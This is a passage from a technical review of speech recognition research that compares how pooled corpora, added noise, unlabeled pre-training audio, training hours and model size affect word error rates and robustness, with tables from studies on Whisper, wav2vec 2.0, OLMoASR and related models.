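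| Hours of telephone speech | Starting from the pooled model (WER, %) | Starting from the search and dictation model (WER, %) | Starting from scratch (WER, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.9 | 31.4 | – |
| 10 | 13.2 | 16.3 | – |
| 30 | 12.2 | 14.6 | – |
| 100 | 11.3 | 13.0 | – |
| 700 | 10.1 | 10.9 | 13.5 |

With ten hours of telephone speech, the pooled model slightly outperformed the model trained from scratch on 700 hours. With all 700 hours, the pooled model's WER was a quarter lower than the other model's.

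Fine-tuning on telephone speech also helped the model trained on narrower data. The pooled model's lead over it shrank from 10.5 points without telephone speech to 3.1 points after ten hours and 0.8 points after 700 hours. Broad training was therefore most valuable when the developers had no labeled speech from the target domain. Narayanan and colleagues mention that fine-tuning raised error on the other domains, but they give no figures. They also report that adding the telephone speech to the full training pool avoided most of that increase.

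### Public corpora, alone and together

Google's data are private, but Likhomanenko and colleagues, then at Facebook, ran a similar experiment on public corpora, using a CTC network with 270 million parameters. They trained it on each of five corpora separately and on all five together, then tested every model on every corpus. They also tested the models on CHiME-6 and a private collection of social media videos, which none of them had trained on. The figures below are for the networks without a separate language model.

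| Training corpus (hours) | WSJ | TED-LIUM | Common Voice | LibriSpeech test-other | Video, clean (unseen) | CHiME-6 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSJ (82) | 11.7 | 42.1 | 78.0 | 54.0 | 66.3 | 95.8 |
| TED-LIUM (452) | 9.9 | 7.9 | 36.7 | 22.6 | 24.1 | 70.5 |
| Common Voice (693) | 9.7 | 47.0 | 15.4 | 39.1 | 65.4 | 77.9 |
| LibriSpeech (960) | 7.9 | 13.0 | 29.9 | 6.8 | 28.5 | 79.6 |
| Switchboard and Fisher, telephone (2,300) | 9.5 | 12.4 | 50.7 | 28.6 | 28.8 | 67.0 |
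| All five (4,500) | 2.0 | 5.7 | 13.2 | 5.9 | 16.0 | 56.9 |

The pooled model has the lowest error in every column. On the clean videos it comes within 1.4 points of a model the team trained on 5,000 hours of the same kind of video. The gap is 3.3 points on noisier videos and 5 points on the hardest ones. As at Google, a little in-domain speech was enough to close the gap. After fine-tuning on one hour of video, the pooled model had about the same error rates as the video-trained model on all three sets.

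The amount of training data explains some of the single-corpus results but not others. The model trained on 82 hours of newspaper readings did worse on newspaper readings than all four models trained on other kinds of speech, evidently because its corpus was too small. On the unseen clean videos, however, the model trained on 452 hours of TED talks did better than those trained on 960 hours of audiobooks or 2,300 hours of telephone calls. The telephone model did worse partly because telephone audio lacks the higher frequencies, but the audiobooks do not have this limitation.

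Not every kind of diversity helps. Common Voice has many voices and microphones, but the model trained on it had a WER of 65.4% on the clean videos, almost as high as that of the model trained on 82 hours of newspaper readings. The corpus is narrow in style because its sentences are all read aloud and average only ten words.

Transfer between two corpora can also work much better in one direction than the other. *Swivuriso* (2025), which presents a collection of speech in seven South African languages, reports fine-tuning one version of Whisper on that collection and another on an older corpus, NCHLT. The NCHLT version's WER was 57 points higher on Swivuriso than on NCHLT, while the Swivuriso version's WER was only 5 points higher on NCHLT than on Swivuriso.

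The pooled model in the Facebook experiment trained on about twice as many hours of speech as the largest single corpus contained. It also trained for 14 days, while the others trained for one to three days on the same number of processors. Its advantage therefore combines the effects of broader data, more data and more computation.

The benefit of pooling also depends on the type of recognizer. Nguyen, Stüker and Waibel (2020), in *Toward Cross-Domain Speech Recognition with End-to-End Models*, pooled 1,282 hours of telephone calls, lectures, audiobooks and broadcast news. Pooling reduced an encoder-decoder model's WER from 22.9% to 18.2% on telephone calls and from 10.3% to 7.6% on audiobooks. In an older "hybrid" system, with separate acoustic and language models, WER stayed at 18.3% on telephone calls and fell from 5.9% to 5.8% on audiobooks. Lectures and news, which sound more alike,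 each improved by about a point.

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the newer models are better at learning features that extend over long stretches of speech. A simpler explanation may be that the encoder-decoder benefited more from the added text. It had only its training transcripts, and pooling gave it several times as many, whereas the hybrid system already had a language model suited to each test domain. If so, part of a pooled model's apparent acoustic robustness comes from modeling English better.

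The same team found that a small network given only 11 consecutive frames of sound could identify which of the four corpora they came from with 92.6% accuracy. A recognizer trained on the pooled corpora could therefore learn to handle each corpus separately instead of learning to recognize speech in general. High scores on those corpora can't rule this out, so scores on the unseen test sets are more informative.

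*SpeechStew* (2021) combined AMI, Broadcast News, Common Voice, LibriSpeech, Switchboard and Fisher, TED-LIUM and WSJ, 5,140 hours in all, without adjusting the share of any corpus. Most of its headline results are on corpora in this training pool. Without a separate language model, the model reached 9.0% WER on AMI's headset recordings and 4.7% on Switchboard. The main test of transfer was CHiME-6, which was not in the pool. After fine-tuning on CHiME-6, the model reached 38.9%, close to the 38.6% of a strong hybrid system built for those recordings. This is evidence that a broad model adapts well to a small, difficult corpus, but like Google's ten-hour result, it does not measure robustness without tuning.

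Researchers still use this recipe. *DeCRED* (2025) describes a similar pool of roughly 6,000 hours that leaves out AMI to keep it as an unseen test set. The developers also standardized the transcripts, because a model trained on several corpora can overfit to their different annotation styles.

### Simulated noise and codecs

Developers can also widen the acoustic range of a training set by distorting the speech they already have. This increases one kind of diversity while the hours of original speech stay the same, so it avoids the main weakness of pooling experiments.

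Narayanan and colleagues simulated rooms with up to four noise sources and, separately, passed recordings through lossy codecs, which compress audio for transmission. For a model trained only on search and dictation, adding simulated noise to the training data cut WER on noisy dictation from 30.6% to 12.3% and raised WER on clean dictation only from 7.7% to 7.8%.

Adding noise to the pooled model's training data lowered the error rate on noisy dictation from 24.5% to 15.5%, but raised it from 7.6% to 8.4% on clean dictation and from 20.9% to 22.3% on the held-out telephone conversations. Codec simulation also raised the telephone error rate, to 22.8%, and clearly helped only with heavily compressed MP3 audio. The team had added noise only to voice search, dictation and call-center speech, which make up less than a quarter of the pool, so relatively few training examples contained added noise.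 The team also suggests that handling many domains, sampling rates and noises at once is harder for a network.

Facebook got better results when Likhomanenko and colleagues fine-tuned their pooled model on its own training data with added noise and echo. The largest gain was on CHiME-6, where WER fell from 56.9% to 51.7%. Its recordings of noisy, echoing dinner parties are the test data that the distortions most resemble. WER fell from 16.0% to 15.6% on the clean videos and rose by half a point on Switchboard. Artificial variety thus seems to help with the conditions it imitates, and it can do slight harm elsewhere.

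### Adding unlabeled audio

Wav2vec models are pre-trained on unlabeled audio and fine-tuned on labeled audio, so an experimenter can vary the domain of each separately. Hsu, Sriram and colleagues did this in *Robust wav2vec 2.0* (2021) with audiobooks, TED talks and telephone conversations. They pre-trained a model on each of the seven possible combinations, then fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on ten labeled hours from each domain, which gave 21 models. They used the same number of pre-training steps every time, so a larger pool of audio did not mean more computation.

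Unlabeled audio from the test domain helped in every case, even when the labels came from another domain. For example, a model pre-trained on talks and audiobooks, then fine-tuned on ten hours of labeled talks, had a word error rate of 29.7% on telephone calls. Adding unlabeled telephone audio to the pre-training data lowered this to 17.4%, and using telephone labels as well would have lowered it to 10.8%. The unlabeled audio therefore closed 65% of the gap between 29.7% and 10.8%.

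The paper's main result comes from a larger model, pre-trained on 60,000 hours of audiobooks as well as telephone speech and Common Voice. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned it on all of LibriSpeech and tested it on three sets of telephone calls. They used the LibriSpeech model from the Facebook experiment as the baseline and their own model fine-tuned on Switchboard as the target.

| Telephone test set | LibriSpeech labels, no pre-training (WER, %) | LibriSpeech labels, broad pre-training (WER, %) | Telephone labels, broad pre-training (WER, %) | Gap closed (%) |
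|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-03S | 27.5 | 13.0 | 7.7 | 73.2 |
| Switchboard | 19.3 | 9.8 | 4.9 | 66.0 |
| CallHome | 26.4 | 14.6 | 9.9 | 71.5 |

The baseline had no pre-training, so these percentages include any contribution from the 60,000 hours of audiobooks as well as that of the telephone audio. The 65% from the smaller experiment is a better measure of the telephone audio's own contribution.

This larger model was fine-tuned only on LibriSpeech, yet its WER was 5.4% on TED-LIUM, which was not in the training data for either stage. The Facebook model trained only on LibriSpeech scored 9.4%, and the pooled Facebook model, which was trained on TED-LIUM, scored 5.7%. Fine-tuning on one narrow corpus does not necessarily make a recognizer fragile if its earlier training was broad.

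However, Hsu and colleagues decoded each test set with a language model built from text in that set's domain, which a recognizer facing unfamiliar speech would not have. In tests by Radford's team, a model of the same kind, tuned on LibriSpeech, had a WER of 23.4% on CallHome, compared with 14.6% in Hsu and colleagues' tests. Radford's team used no such language model, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

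The 21 smaller models were also tested on three domains that appeared in neither stage of training: newspaper readings, Common Voice and parliamentary speech. Each figure below is the unweighted mean of the three error rates in the paper.

| Pre-training audio | Tuned on talks (mean WER, %) | Tuned on audiobooks (mean WER, %) | Tuned on telephone calls (mean WER, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | 22.3 | 20.4 | 26.5 |
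| Audiobooks | 20.6 | 19.7 | 27.1 |
| Talks and audiobooks | 17.5 | 16.6 | 21.4 |
| Talks, audiobooks and telephone calls | 17.5 | 17.0 | 18.9 |

Adding a second pre-training domain helped every model. Adding telephone calls as a third helped only the models fine-tuned on telephone calls, although it made the pre-training data both larger and more varied. Hsu and colleagues conclude that three domains are better than two whichever domain the labeled data comes from, but their average covers six test sets, three of which match a pre-training domain. On unfamiliar speech, the third domain helped little unless it matched the labeled data.

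### Unlabeled audio at a fixed size

In one experiment, Hsu and colleagues kept the total amount of pre-training data at 450 hours and varied only the proportions of talks and audiobooks. They tested on the harder LibriSpeech development set.

| Talks / audiobooks (hours) | Tuned on talks (WER, %) | Tuned on audiobooks (WER, %) | Tuned on telephone calls (WER, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 / 0 | 23.1 | 16.1 | 28.7 |
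| 337.5 / 112.5 | 16.0 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| 225 / 225 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 18.3 |
| 112.5 / 337.5 | 14.2 | 11.0 | 18.8 |
| 0 / 450 | 15.7 | 10.8 | 18.9 |

Replacing a quarter of the talks with audiobooks produced most of the possible improvement without adding hours of audio. The model fine-tuned on talks did better when pre-trained on a mixture than on audiobooks alone. The team suggests this is because pre-training should include some audio like the labeled data and some like the test data.

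The model fine-tuned on telephone calls is the closest test here of whether diversity itself helps, because neither kind of pre-training audio matches its labeled data. Pre-training on an even mixture of the two beat pre-training on audiobooks alone by only 0.6 points. The other results in the table mainly reflect how closely the pre-training audio matches the test audio.

The proportion of matching audio also seems to have mattered more than the total amount. When 100 hours of audiobooks were added to the full 450 hours of talks, the model tuned on talks had a WER of 18.8%. When 112.5 hours of audiobooks replaced the same amount of talks, its WER was 16.0%, with about 100 fewer hours of audio in total. Each figure comes from a single training run.

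### Changing one property of the recordings

In *Measuring the Impact of Domain Factors in Self-Supervised Pre-Training*, Sanabria, Hsu and colleagues (2022) altered one property of the pre-training audio at a time rather than swapping whole corpora. They synthesized speech from text, or cut up and rearranged real recordings, and pre-trained wav2vec 2.0 on the resulting audio, usually 960 hours of it. They then fine-tuned each model on the same ten hours of real LibriSpeech.

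The number of speakers had a large effect. When one artificial voice read all the text, WER on the harder LibriSpeech development set was 54.1%. Dividing the same text and total length among more voices lowered WER to 46.6% with 10 voices, 40.9% with 50 and 39.3% with 100. Since the amount of data was fixed, the gain came from the variety of speakers, and most of it came from the first 50 voices.

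Vocabulary and grammar mattered much less. In these tests the team kept the first layers of an already trained network, so the baselines differ. When a single artificial voice read telephone transcripts instead of audiobook text, WER rose from 37.1% to 39.7%. Shuffling the words in each synthesized sentence raised WER only from 35.5% to 36.5%, but shuffling the individual speech sounds raised it to 46.6%. By contrast, when Hsu's team pre-trained on real telephone recordings instead of audiobooks, the error nearly doubled, so most of the harm from mismatched pre-training seems to come from sound rather than wording.

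Synthetic speech is a poor substitute for real speech, since pre-training on the original LibriSpeech recordings gave 19.3%. Sanabria and colleagues also left out microphones, rooms and background noise, which are among the main differences between audiobooks and dinner parties. They tested only on LibriSpeech, so their results show which kinds of variety help a model learn, but not which ones protect it from a distribution shift.

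### When hours and breadth rise together

Recent pooling experiments have much the same weakness as the older ones. In *Mind the Gap*, Polok, Medennikov and colleagues (2026) adapted a version of Whisper to conversations in which several people talk at once, using artificial conversations spliced together from single-speaker recordings. Five sources, including audiobooks, parliamentary speech and meetings, supplied 500 simulated hours each, and the pooled set contained all 2,500. They measured performance with a form of WER that also accounts for who spoke and when.

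The pooled model beat the best single-source model on both meeting collections, by 1.5 and 1.8 points. The team concludes that diverse sources are better than an exact domain match, but the pool included speech from both meeting collections and was five times as large as each single source. On Mixer6, the one test collection that supplied no training speech, the pooled model scored 14.7%, the same as the model trained on audiobooks alone and slightly worse than the model trained on either meeting source. The right comparison would have been a 500-hour pool drawn from all five sources.

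Polok and colleagues also report that training on the pooled artificial data gave a lower average error rate than training on real meeting recordings, 10.0% versus 10.9%. That advantage comes entirely from three test sets of artificially mixed audiobook speech. Training on the real recordings gave better results on all three test sets of real conversation.

Carvalho, Teixeira and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the potential and limitations of Model Merging for Multi-Domain Adaptation*, fine-tuned Whisper on ten corpora of European Portuguese, about 350 hours in total. Mean WER on five unseen European Portuguese collections fell from 25.2% to 17.7%. About two-thirds of that gain came from two sets of children's speech, while WER on Common Voice rose slightly. Carvalho and colleagues also fine-tuned a separate model on each corpus but tested each model only on its own domain, so the results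 don't show whether training on ten corpora transfers better than training on one.

Parcollet, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *Loquacious Set*, trained the same network on 2,500 and 25,000 hours of speech from five sources. The sources grew at different rates, which helps somewhat to separate the effect of in-domain data from that of diversity. The audiobooks grew from 500 to 11,000 hours, and WER on LibriSpeech test-other fell from 10.1% to 6.0%. The parliamentary speech grew only from 500 to 550 hours, and WER on the parliamentary test set fell only from 8.8% to 7.9%. Adding more than 20,000 hours of mostly other speech thus did little for the parliamentary recordings, even though the larger run also had twice as many training steps.

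Speech from other domains did help somewhat, however. Parcollet and colleagues trained a second network twice, once on 13,000 hours of audiobooks, Common Voice and parliamentary speech, and once on the same data plus about 12,000 hours of web recordings. With the web recordings, WER fell from 16.6% to 14.6% on Common Voice and by 0.3 and 0.6 points on the other two test sets. These gains must come from the added web speech, but 12,000 more hours of audiobooks might have produced some of them too.

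Adding speech from a new domain also adds hours of training data. An easy way to account for this is to measure the effect of hours separately and subtract it. *How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) describes such a check for Kikuyu, a language of Kenya. The researchers fine-tuned models on 200 hours of general speech, then on the same speech plus 38 hours about agriculture. From models trained on different amounts of general speech, they estimated that another 38 hours of it would lower the character error rate by less than one percentage point. The improvement on agricultural speech was much larger, so they attribute most of it to the match in domain.

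*A Study of Data Selection Strategies for Pre-training Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Whetten, Parcollet and colleagues, 2026) instead held the hours fixed from the start. It pre-trained models on different halves of a varied 25,000-hour collection and tuned each on the same 250 labeled hours. A random half led to a WER of 18.5%. Halves balanced by acoustic character or by meaning both gave 18.4%, and one balanced by speaker gave 18.0%, the only significant gain among the three. Choosing the longest utterances gave the lowest WER, 17.8%. But a random half of a varied collection is already varied, and the test speech came from the same collection, so the study tests fine adjustments to a broad pool and doesn't compare a broad pool with a narrow one.

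## Experiments that change the hours and keep the source

Both teams that trained recognizers on web audio varied the hours without adding domains by drawing random samples of different sizes from their own collections. Radford and colleagues found that English error fell steeply up to some tens of thousands of hours and very little after that. Ngo and colleagues started with samples of about the size at which that improvement slowed, and found only small gains from larger ones.

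### Whisper trained on 3,405 to 681,070 hours

Radford's team trained separate 769-million-parameter models on 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 8% of Whisper's data and compared them with one trained on all of it. For each subset, they kept the version that did best on held-out data. The English figures below are averages over 12 test sets, and the multilingual figures come from FLEURS. The per-doubling columns are calculated from the team's error rates.

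| Training hours | English WER (%) | Fewer English errors per doubling (%) | Multilingual WER (%) | Fewer multilingual errors per doubling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5 | – | 92.4 | – |
| 6,811 | 19.6 | 36 | 72.7 | 21 |
| 13,621 | 14.4 | 27 | 56.6 | 22 |
| 27,243 | 12.3 | 15 | 45.0 | 20 |
| 54,486 | 10.9 | 11 | 36.4 | 19 |
| 681,070 | 9.9 | 2.6 | 29.2 | 5.9 |

The hours include other languages and translation, so the smallest sample held only about 2,200 hours of transcribed English.

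English WER fell by about 64% as the training data grew from 3,405 to 54,486 hours. Each of those four doublings removed about 23% of the errors on average. The full dataset is 12.5 times as large, or 3.64 more doublings, but WER fell by only one more percentage point, which is about 2.6% of the errors per doubling.

The 23% is an average over a curve that was already flattening. A formula with a floor fits the English figures better than a constant rate does. If 9.8 points of error never go away and the rest halves with each doubling of the hours, the formula gives 30.5, 20.2, 15.0, 12.4, 11.1 and 9.9, all within 0.6 points of the measured values. Six measurements can't establish that such a floor exists, and if it does, it may be specific to this model or to web captions rather than a general limit of speech recognition.

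The number of hours clearly matters when the dataset is small, since 3,405 hours of varied web audio did not make this large model robust. It averaged a 30.5% word error rate, about as bad as the 29.3% that wav2vec 2.0 Large, trained only on audiobooks, averaged on a similar group of test sets.

### Under-trained, or close to human accuracy?

Radford and colleagues offer two explanations for the flattening. The best models may be under-trained for so much data, in which case longer training and larger models would help. Or speech recognition may be nearing the limit of what more data can improve. For English, they suggest this could be because the models are close to human accuracy.

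The multilingual results favor under-training as the explanation for the slowdown. Each doubling of the training hours removed about a fifth of the errors up to 54,486 hours, but only 5.9% after that. With an error rate of 29.2%, the model was surely not close to human accuracy in most of those languages, so something other than nearing that limit must have slowed its progress. But English progress began to slow much earlier, while the other languages were still improving steadily, and under-training on the full dataset can't explain that.

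OpenAI later tested part of the under-training explanation by training the largest Whisper model for 2.5 times as many passes over the data, with added measures against overfitting. In Ngo and colleagues' tables, that model has an average word error rate of 12.1% on 14 English test sets, compared with 12.2% for the original. Whisper's English-only medium model averages 12.4%, so doubling the number of parameters and training for longer together lowered the error rate by about 0.3 points.

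The remaining explanation is some limit on English accuracy, although human accuracy may not set that limit. Professional transcribers were only slightly better than Whisper on 25 recordings, but nobody measured human error on all 12 test sets. On Switchboard, NVIDIA's CTC model makes far fewer errors than Whisper large-v2, so Whisper had not reached the limit there. The NVIDIA model had probably trained on similar calls, which suggests that Whisper's web audio lacked something useful for Switchboard and that more of the same audio would supply it only slowly.

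### OLMoASR with the total audio held constant

Ngo and colleagues trained 74-million-parameter models on samples of about 50,000, 220,000, 440,000, 680,000, 880,000 and 1 million hours of their filtered web audio. Every model processed the same total amount of audio, so those with smaller samples processed each recording more often.

Going from 50,000 hours to the full million lowered average WER by 2.1 points on 14 sets of short recordings and by 0.6 points on seven sets of long ones. The decline on short recordings was oddly uneven, with WER falling by 0.9 points between 50,000 and 220,000 hours, staying about level up to 880,000 hours, and then falling by another 1.5 points in the last step to the full million.

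Those two drops add up to 2.4 points, not 2.1. Either WER rose by about 0.3 points along the supposedly level stretch, or one of the figures is slightly wrong. That discrepancy is small. The last step is harder to believe, because it added only 18% more audio but lowered WER more than the fourfold increase at the start of the curve did. With one model at each size, chance differences between training runs could account for much of that last drop. Up to 880,000 hours, WER fell by only 0.6 to 0.9 points in total.

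Ngo's team reports changes in error rate rather than the error rates themselves. The published OLMoASR model of the same size, trained on 440,000 hours, has an average error rate of 16.6% on short recordings. If the error rate levelled off near that figure, the full 20-fold increase in training hours removed an average of about 3% of the errors per doubling, close to the 2.6% for Whisper over a similar range.

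The same team also retrained its largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 680,000 hours instead of 440,000. Average WER fell from 13.0% to 12.6% on short recordings and rose from 11.4% to 11.5% on long ones. Two-thirds of the improvement on short recordings came from CallHome, Switchboard and CHiME-6. The rise on long recordings came almost entirely from one set of talk-show segments full of uncommon words. These differences are not much larger than the variation between models trained on the same data. OLMoASR's medium model, with half as many parameters, averages 12.8% on short recordings after training on the same 440,000 hours, slightly better than the larger model's 13.0%.

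### Repeated audio and model size

Radford's team trained each Whisper model for as long as its sample was useful, so the amount of training could change along with the hours. The Whisper curve therefore shows the combined gain from collecting more audio and training on it properly. Ngo's team instead fixed the amount of training, so the OLMoASR curve shows the gain from replacing repeated audio with new audio.

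According to the published settings, each OLMoASR model processed about 268 million clips. If every clip lasted the full 30 seconds, that is 2.2 million hours of audio, or about 45 passes over the smallest sample and two over the largest. Whisper's original training schedule covered its full dataset two to three times.

Fine-tuning on a small amount of audio repeated many times produces more errors than the same amount of training on a larger set. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) describes fine-tuning several recognizers on clips from 50 languages. A small Whisper model's character error rate was 9.1 points lower after three passes over up to a thousand clips per language than after 24 passes over a hundred, although it processed the same number of clips in both cases. *Neyshekar* (2026) reports a similar result for Persian. After 1,425 training updates, a small Whisper model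 had a WER of 26.3% with about 28 passes over 5 hours of speech, and 14.5% with fewer than two passes over 91.5 hours.

OLMoASR's smallest sample was hundreds of times larger than either of these datasets. At that scale, 45 passes made the model only about two points worse, so 50,000 distinct hours may already have contained most of what a model of this size could learn.

Model size limits how far this result applies. At 440,000 hours, OLMoASR's error rate on short recordings averages 16.6% with 74 million parameters and 12.8% with 769 million. The tenfold increase in parameters lowered the error rate by 3.8 points, nearly twice the reduction the small model got from a 20-fold increase in hours. Ngo and colleagues suggest that the small model may have been unable to use the extra data.

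Parcollet and colleagues give a clearer example at a smaller scale. Their 250-hour and 2,500-hour training sets draw equally on the same five sources, so the mix stays constant. With 250 hours, increasing the network from 25 million to 100 million parameters lowered WER only from 24.3% to 23.8%. With 2,500 hours, the same change lowered it from 14.3% to 12.4%. The larger network helped little without enough speech to train it, and the extra speech helped the smaller network less, lowering its WER by 10.0 points compared with 11.4 for the larger one.

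### Do more hours make a recognizer more robust?

Determining whether more hours from the same source improve effective robustness would take a plot of effective robustness against hours. A falling average WER is not enough, and neither web-data team provides such a plot. Radford and colleagues measure effective robustness for finished models but give only average WER for models trained on subsamples. Ngo and colleagues come closer with a plot that includes models trained on different amounts of audio, but they meant it to compare web audio with academic corpora, and it has no axis for hours.

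The two versions of OLMoASR's largest model, trained on 440,000 and 680,000 hours, allow a rough check of whether more hours improve robustness. With more hours, WER on LibriSpeech test-clean rose from 2.6% to 2.7%, while mean WER on the five shifted sets that Ngo's team uses for robustness fell from 23.1% to 22.7%. Effective robustness therefore increased by at least 0.4 points, but a difference this small between two single runs could easily be chance.

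*Distil-Whisper* (2023) describes a faster version of Whisper large-v2 with the same encoder, frozen during training, and only two of the original 32 decoder layers. Its developers trained the smaller decoder to reproduce Whisper's own transcripts of English speech from nine corpora. They varied the hours of training speech and reported error separately for 11 validation sets from familiar sources and three from unfamiliar ones.

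| Training hours | Familiar sources (WER, %) | Unfamiliar sources (WER, %) |
|---|---|---|
| 435 | 17.1 | 13.8 |
| 871 | 15.1 | 10.5 |
| 1,742 | 14.0 | 9.2 |
| 3,483 | 13.3 | 7.8 |
| 6,966 | 13.0 | 7.7 |
| 13,933 | 12.8 | 7.4 |
| 21,770 | 12.6 | 7.4 |
| Whisper large-v2, for comparison | 12.8 | 5.3 |

The unfamiliar sets happen to be easier and have lower error rates at every sample size, so the changes in error are more informative than the levels. Going from the smallest sample to the largest reduced error by 26% on familiar sources and by 46% on unfamiliar ones. Without a baseline curve of ordinary models, we can't tell how much of the 46% reduction to expect from the improvement on familiar speech.

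Error on unfamiliar speech stops falling at 13,933 hours of training data, where it is 7.4%, two percentage points above Whisper's. When the developers kept 16 decoder layers instead of two and trained on the same full dataset, it fell to 5.4%. The two-layer decoder, rather than a lack of data, caused the plateau, and OLMoASR's 74-million-parameter model may have hit a similar limit.

However, this experiment trained only the decoder. The frozen encoder had already been trained on Whisper's 680,000 hours of audio, so the results show how much speech a decoder needs once the encoder is robust.

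### Other measurements of scale

*OWLS* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on samples of 11,250 to 180,000 hours from 25 public corpora in about 150 languages, then added 180,000 hours of YouTube speech. All the models trained for the same number of steps, as in the OLMoASR experiment.

Chen and colleagues report no out-of-domain English results for different amounts of training data. They test six English benchmarks, but they vary only the model's size in those tests, and all six corpora are in the training data. When they vary the hours, they measure speech recognition on FLEURS, which is also in the training data.

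In several languages, error hardly changed between 22,500 and 180,000 hours, then fell sharply once the training data included the YouTube speech. Chen and colleagues conclude that performance soon stops improving if the extra data add no diversity. On a conference poster about the work, they call the results of scaling training data "less conclusive" than those of scaling the model.

The YouTube audio also added many hours in some of those languages. Korean, one of the paper's examples, grew from 1,000 hours to nearly 11,900. Dutch is better evidence. An eightfold increase in Dutch audio from the original sources had done little, but recognition improved considerably when the YouTube audio increased the total by only 70%, from 1,700 hours to about 2,900. Even so, a fair test would have added the same number of hours from the original corpora.

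The table shows what share of errors each doubling of the training hours removes in experiments that keep the source constant. It allows only a rough comparison, because the models and test sets differ.

| Experiment | Range of hours | Fewer errors per doubling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Parcollet and colleagues, 100 million parameters, test speech from the training sources | 250 to 2,500 | 18 |
| *Distil-Whisper*, unfamiliar sources | 435 to 3,483 | 17 |
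| *Distil-Whisper*, unfamiliar sources | 3,483 to 21,770 | 2 |
| Radford and colleagues, English | 3,405 to 54,486 | 23 |
| Radford and colleagues, English | 54,486 to 681,070 | 2.6 |
| Ngo and colleagues, 74 million parameters (estimate) | 50,000 to 1 million | about 3 |
| Ngo and colleagues, 1.5 billion parameters | 440,000 to 680,000 | about 5 |

The number of hours at which gains run out varies between models. *Distil-Whisper* stopped improving after a few thousand hours because it started with a trained encoder, whereas Whisper was still improving at 27,000. Gains may continue for longer in languages with less training data. *Monsoon* (2026) fine-tuned Whisper's medium model on random samples of spontaneous speech in Hindi, Tamil and Telugu, varying only the hours. Between 1,000 hours and the full corpus of about 3,500, error fell by 11 to 14% on one benchmark and by 21 to 25% on a group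 of others, and none of the curves had flattened.

Counting hours also assumes the transcripts are usable. In Ngo and colleagues' filtering experiments, a small model did much better when trained on 0.9 million filtered hours than on 2 million unfiltered ones.

### What a random sample leaves out

Randomly sampling fewer hours from a collection also removes some of its speakers, programs and microphones. *Deep Speech 2* (2015) reported that error fell by about 40% for each tenfold increase in randomly sampled data. The paper suggests that the number of speakers, places and devices may matter as much as the number of hours, but the researchers didn't have the labels to check. Later experiments that varied the number of speakers within a fixed amount of audio support this idea.

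A sample loses more breadth if the developers draw whole programs than if they draw individual clips. A one-hour program contains 120 clips of 30 seconds. A random 0.5% sample of clips, the size of Whisper's smallest, includes at least one clip from about 45% of such programs, and a 4.8% sample, the size of OLMoASR's smallest, includes at least one from nearly all of them. Samples of whole programs would include only 0.5% and 4.8% of the programs. Both teams describe their samples only by size, so the OLMoASR curve could reflect a 20-fold change in hours with almost no loss of programs, or a 20-fold change in both.

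In the flat part of the curves, the measured gain includes the effect of any added breadth, so hours alone can't have contributed more than that gain, assuming that extra speakers and programs do no harm. Whisper's last 12.5-fold increase in data, which also added new voices, lowered average error by one point. Wav2vec 2.0 Large trails Whisper large-v2 by 16.5 points on the 13 other test sets, so the number of hours beyond about 54,000 explains little of that gap. As the dataset grew to that size, error fell by almost 20 points, and more hours and greater breadth could each have caused much of the fall.

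## Experiments that change the breadth and hold the hours fixed

Subsampling changes breadth along with hours. Experimenters can separate the two by keeping the hours fixed and changing whose speech they include. The largest such experiment compares web audio with a pool of academic corpora at more than 100,000 hours, but the two collections also differ in ways other than breadth. Experiments that vary only the speakers or accents are easier to interpret, though they use far less speech.

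### Web audio and academic corpora at equal hours

Ngo and colleagues trained the same 244-million-parameter network on English speech twice, once on the filtered web audio they had gathered for OLMoASR and once on OWSM-Eng, the English part of the data behind OWSM. OWSM is an open counterpart to Whisper led by Carnegie Mellon University. Its developers pooled 25 public corpora, which Chen and colleagues later reused for OWLS.

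The team compared models that had processed 113,000, 226,000 and 452,000 hours of audio. OWSM-Eng holds 113,000 hours, so the models trained on it made one, two and four passes over the same recordings. Each web-trained model made a single pass over a sample containing its full number of training hours.

On short recordings, the web-trained models had lower average WER at 113,000 and 226,000 hours, but at 452,000 hours the averages for the two collections were only 0.2 points apart. Web audio had a clearer advantage on long recordings, and it also gave lower error on CHiME-6 and CORAAL. Ngo's team presents most of these results as plots without exact error rates, so the direction of the differences is more certain than their size.

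One flaw in this comparison is that the repeated passes put the academic pool at a disadvantage in the two longer runs, though probably a small one. In the same team's subsampling runs, a smaller model lost only about two points when it repeated 50,000 hours about 45 times. Repetition should also have widened the gap on short recordings as training went on, but the gap narrowed.

A more serious flaw is that the academic pool contains the training portions of many of the test sets. *On the Effects of Heterogeneous Data Sources on Speech-to-Text Foundation Models* (Tian, Peng and colleagues, 2024) lists the 25 corpora in OWSM's data. Ten of Ngo's 14 short test sets come from these corpora, if Artie counts as part of Common Voice. CallHome is not on the list, but more than 3,000 hours of similar telephone calls are. Each further pass over the pool fits the model more closely to speech from the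 same sources as the tests, which may be why it nearly caught up on short recordings.

However, training on a corpus does not guarantee a good score on it. The released OWSM model of about this size (version 3.1) trained on those telephone calls and has a WER of 17.4% on Switchboard, while the OLMoASR model with 244 million parameters has 13.2%. On LibriSpeech test-clean, OWSM does better, with 2.5% against 3.0%. OWSM also handles about 150 languages and translation, so the comparison between the released models is less even than the one between the models Ngo's team trained for the experiment.

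Only the comparison at 113,000 hours on CHiME-6 and CORAAL avoids both flaws, because neither collection was repeated in training and the academic pool had no training speech matching those test sets. Web audio had the advantage there. The raw error rates are better evidence of this than effective robustness, which Ngo's team again measured against LibriSpeech, a baseline that favors the web-trained models.

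Ngo and colleagues put OWSM's English data at 113,000 hours in this experiment and at 73,000 hours elsewhere, and the larger figure may count some recordings more than once. Tian's list includes about 12,500 hours of GigaSpeech and about 24,500 hours of GigaST, which pairs GigaSpeech recordings with translations into two languages. If OWSM-Eng includes those copies, even a single pass over it repeated some speech.

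It is also unclear how much of the web audio's advantage comes from breadth. The academic pool is fairly broad, covering meetings, lectures, telephone calls, financial calls and parliamentary debates. But its largest source is Multilingual LibriSpeech, with about 50,000 hours of mostly English audiobooks, so audiobooks probably make up a large part of OWSM-Eng. The web collection is presumably more varied, but Ngo's team did not count the speakers, topics or recording conditions in either collection.

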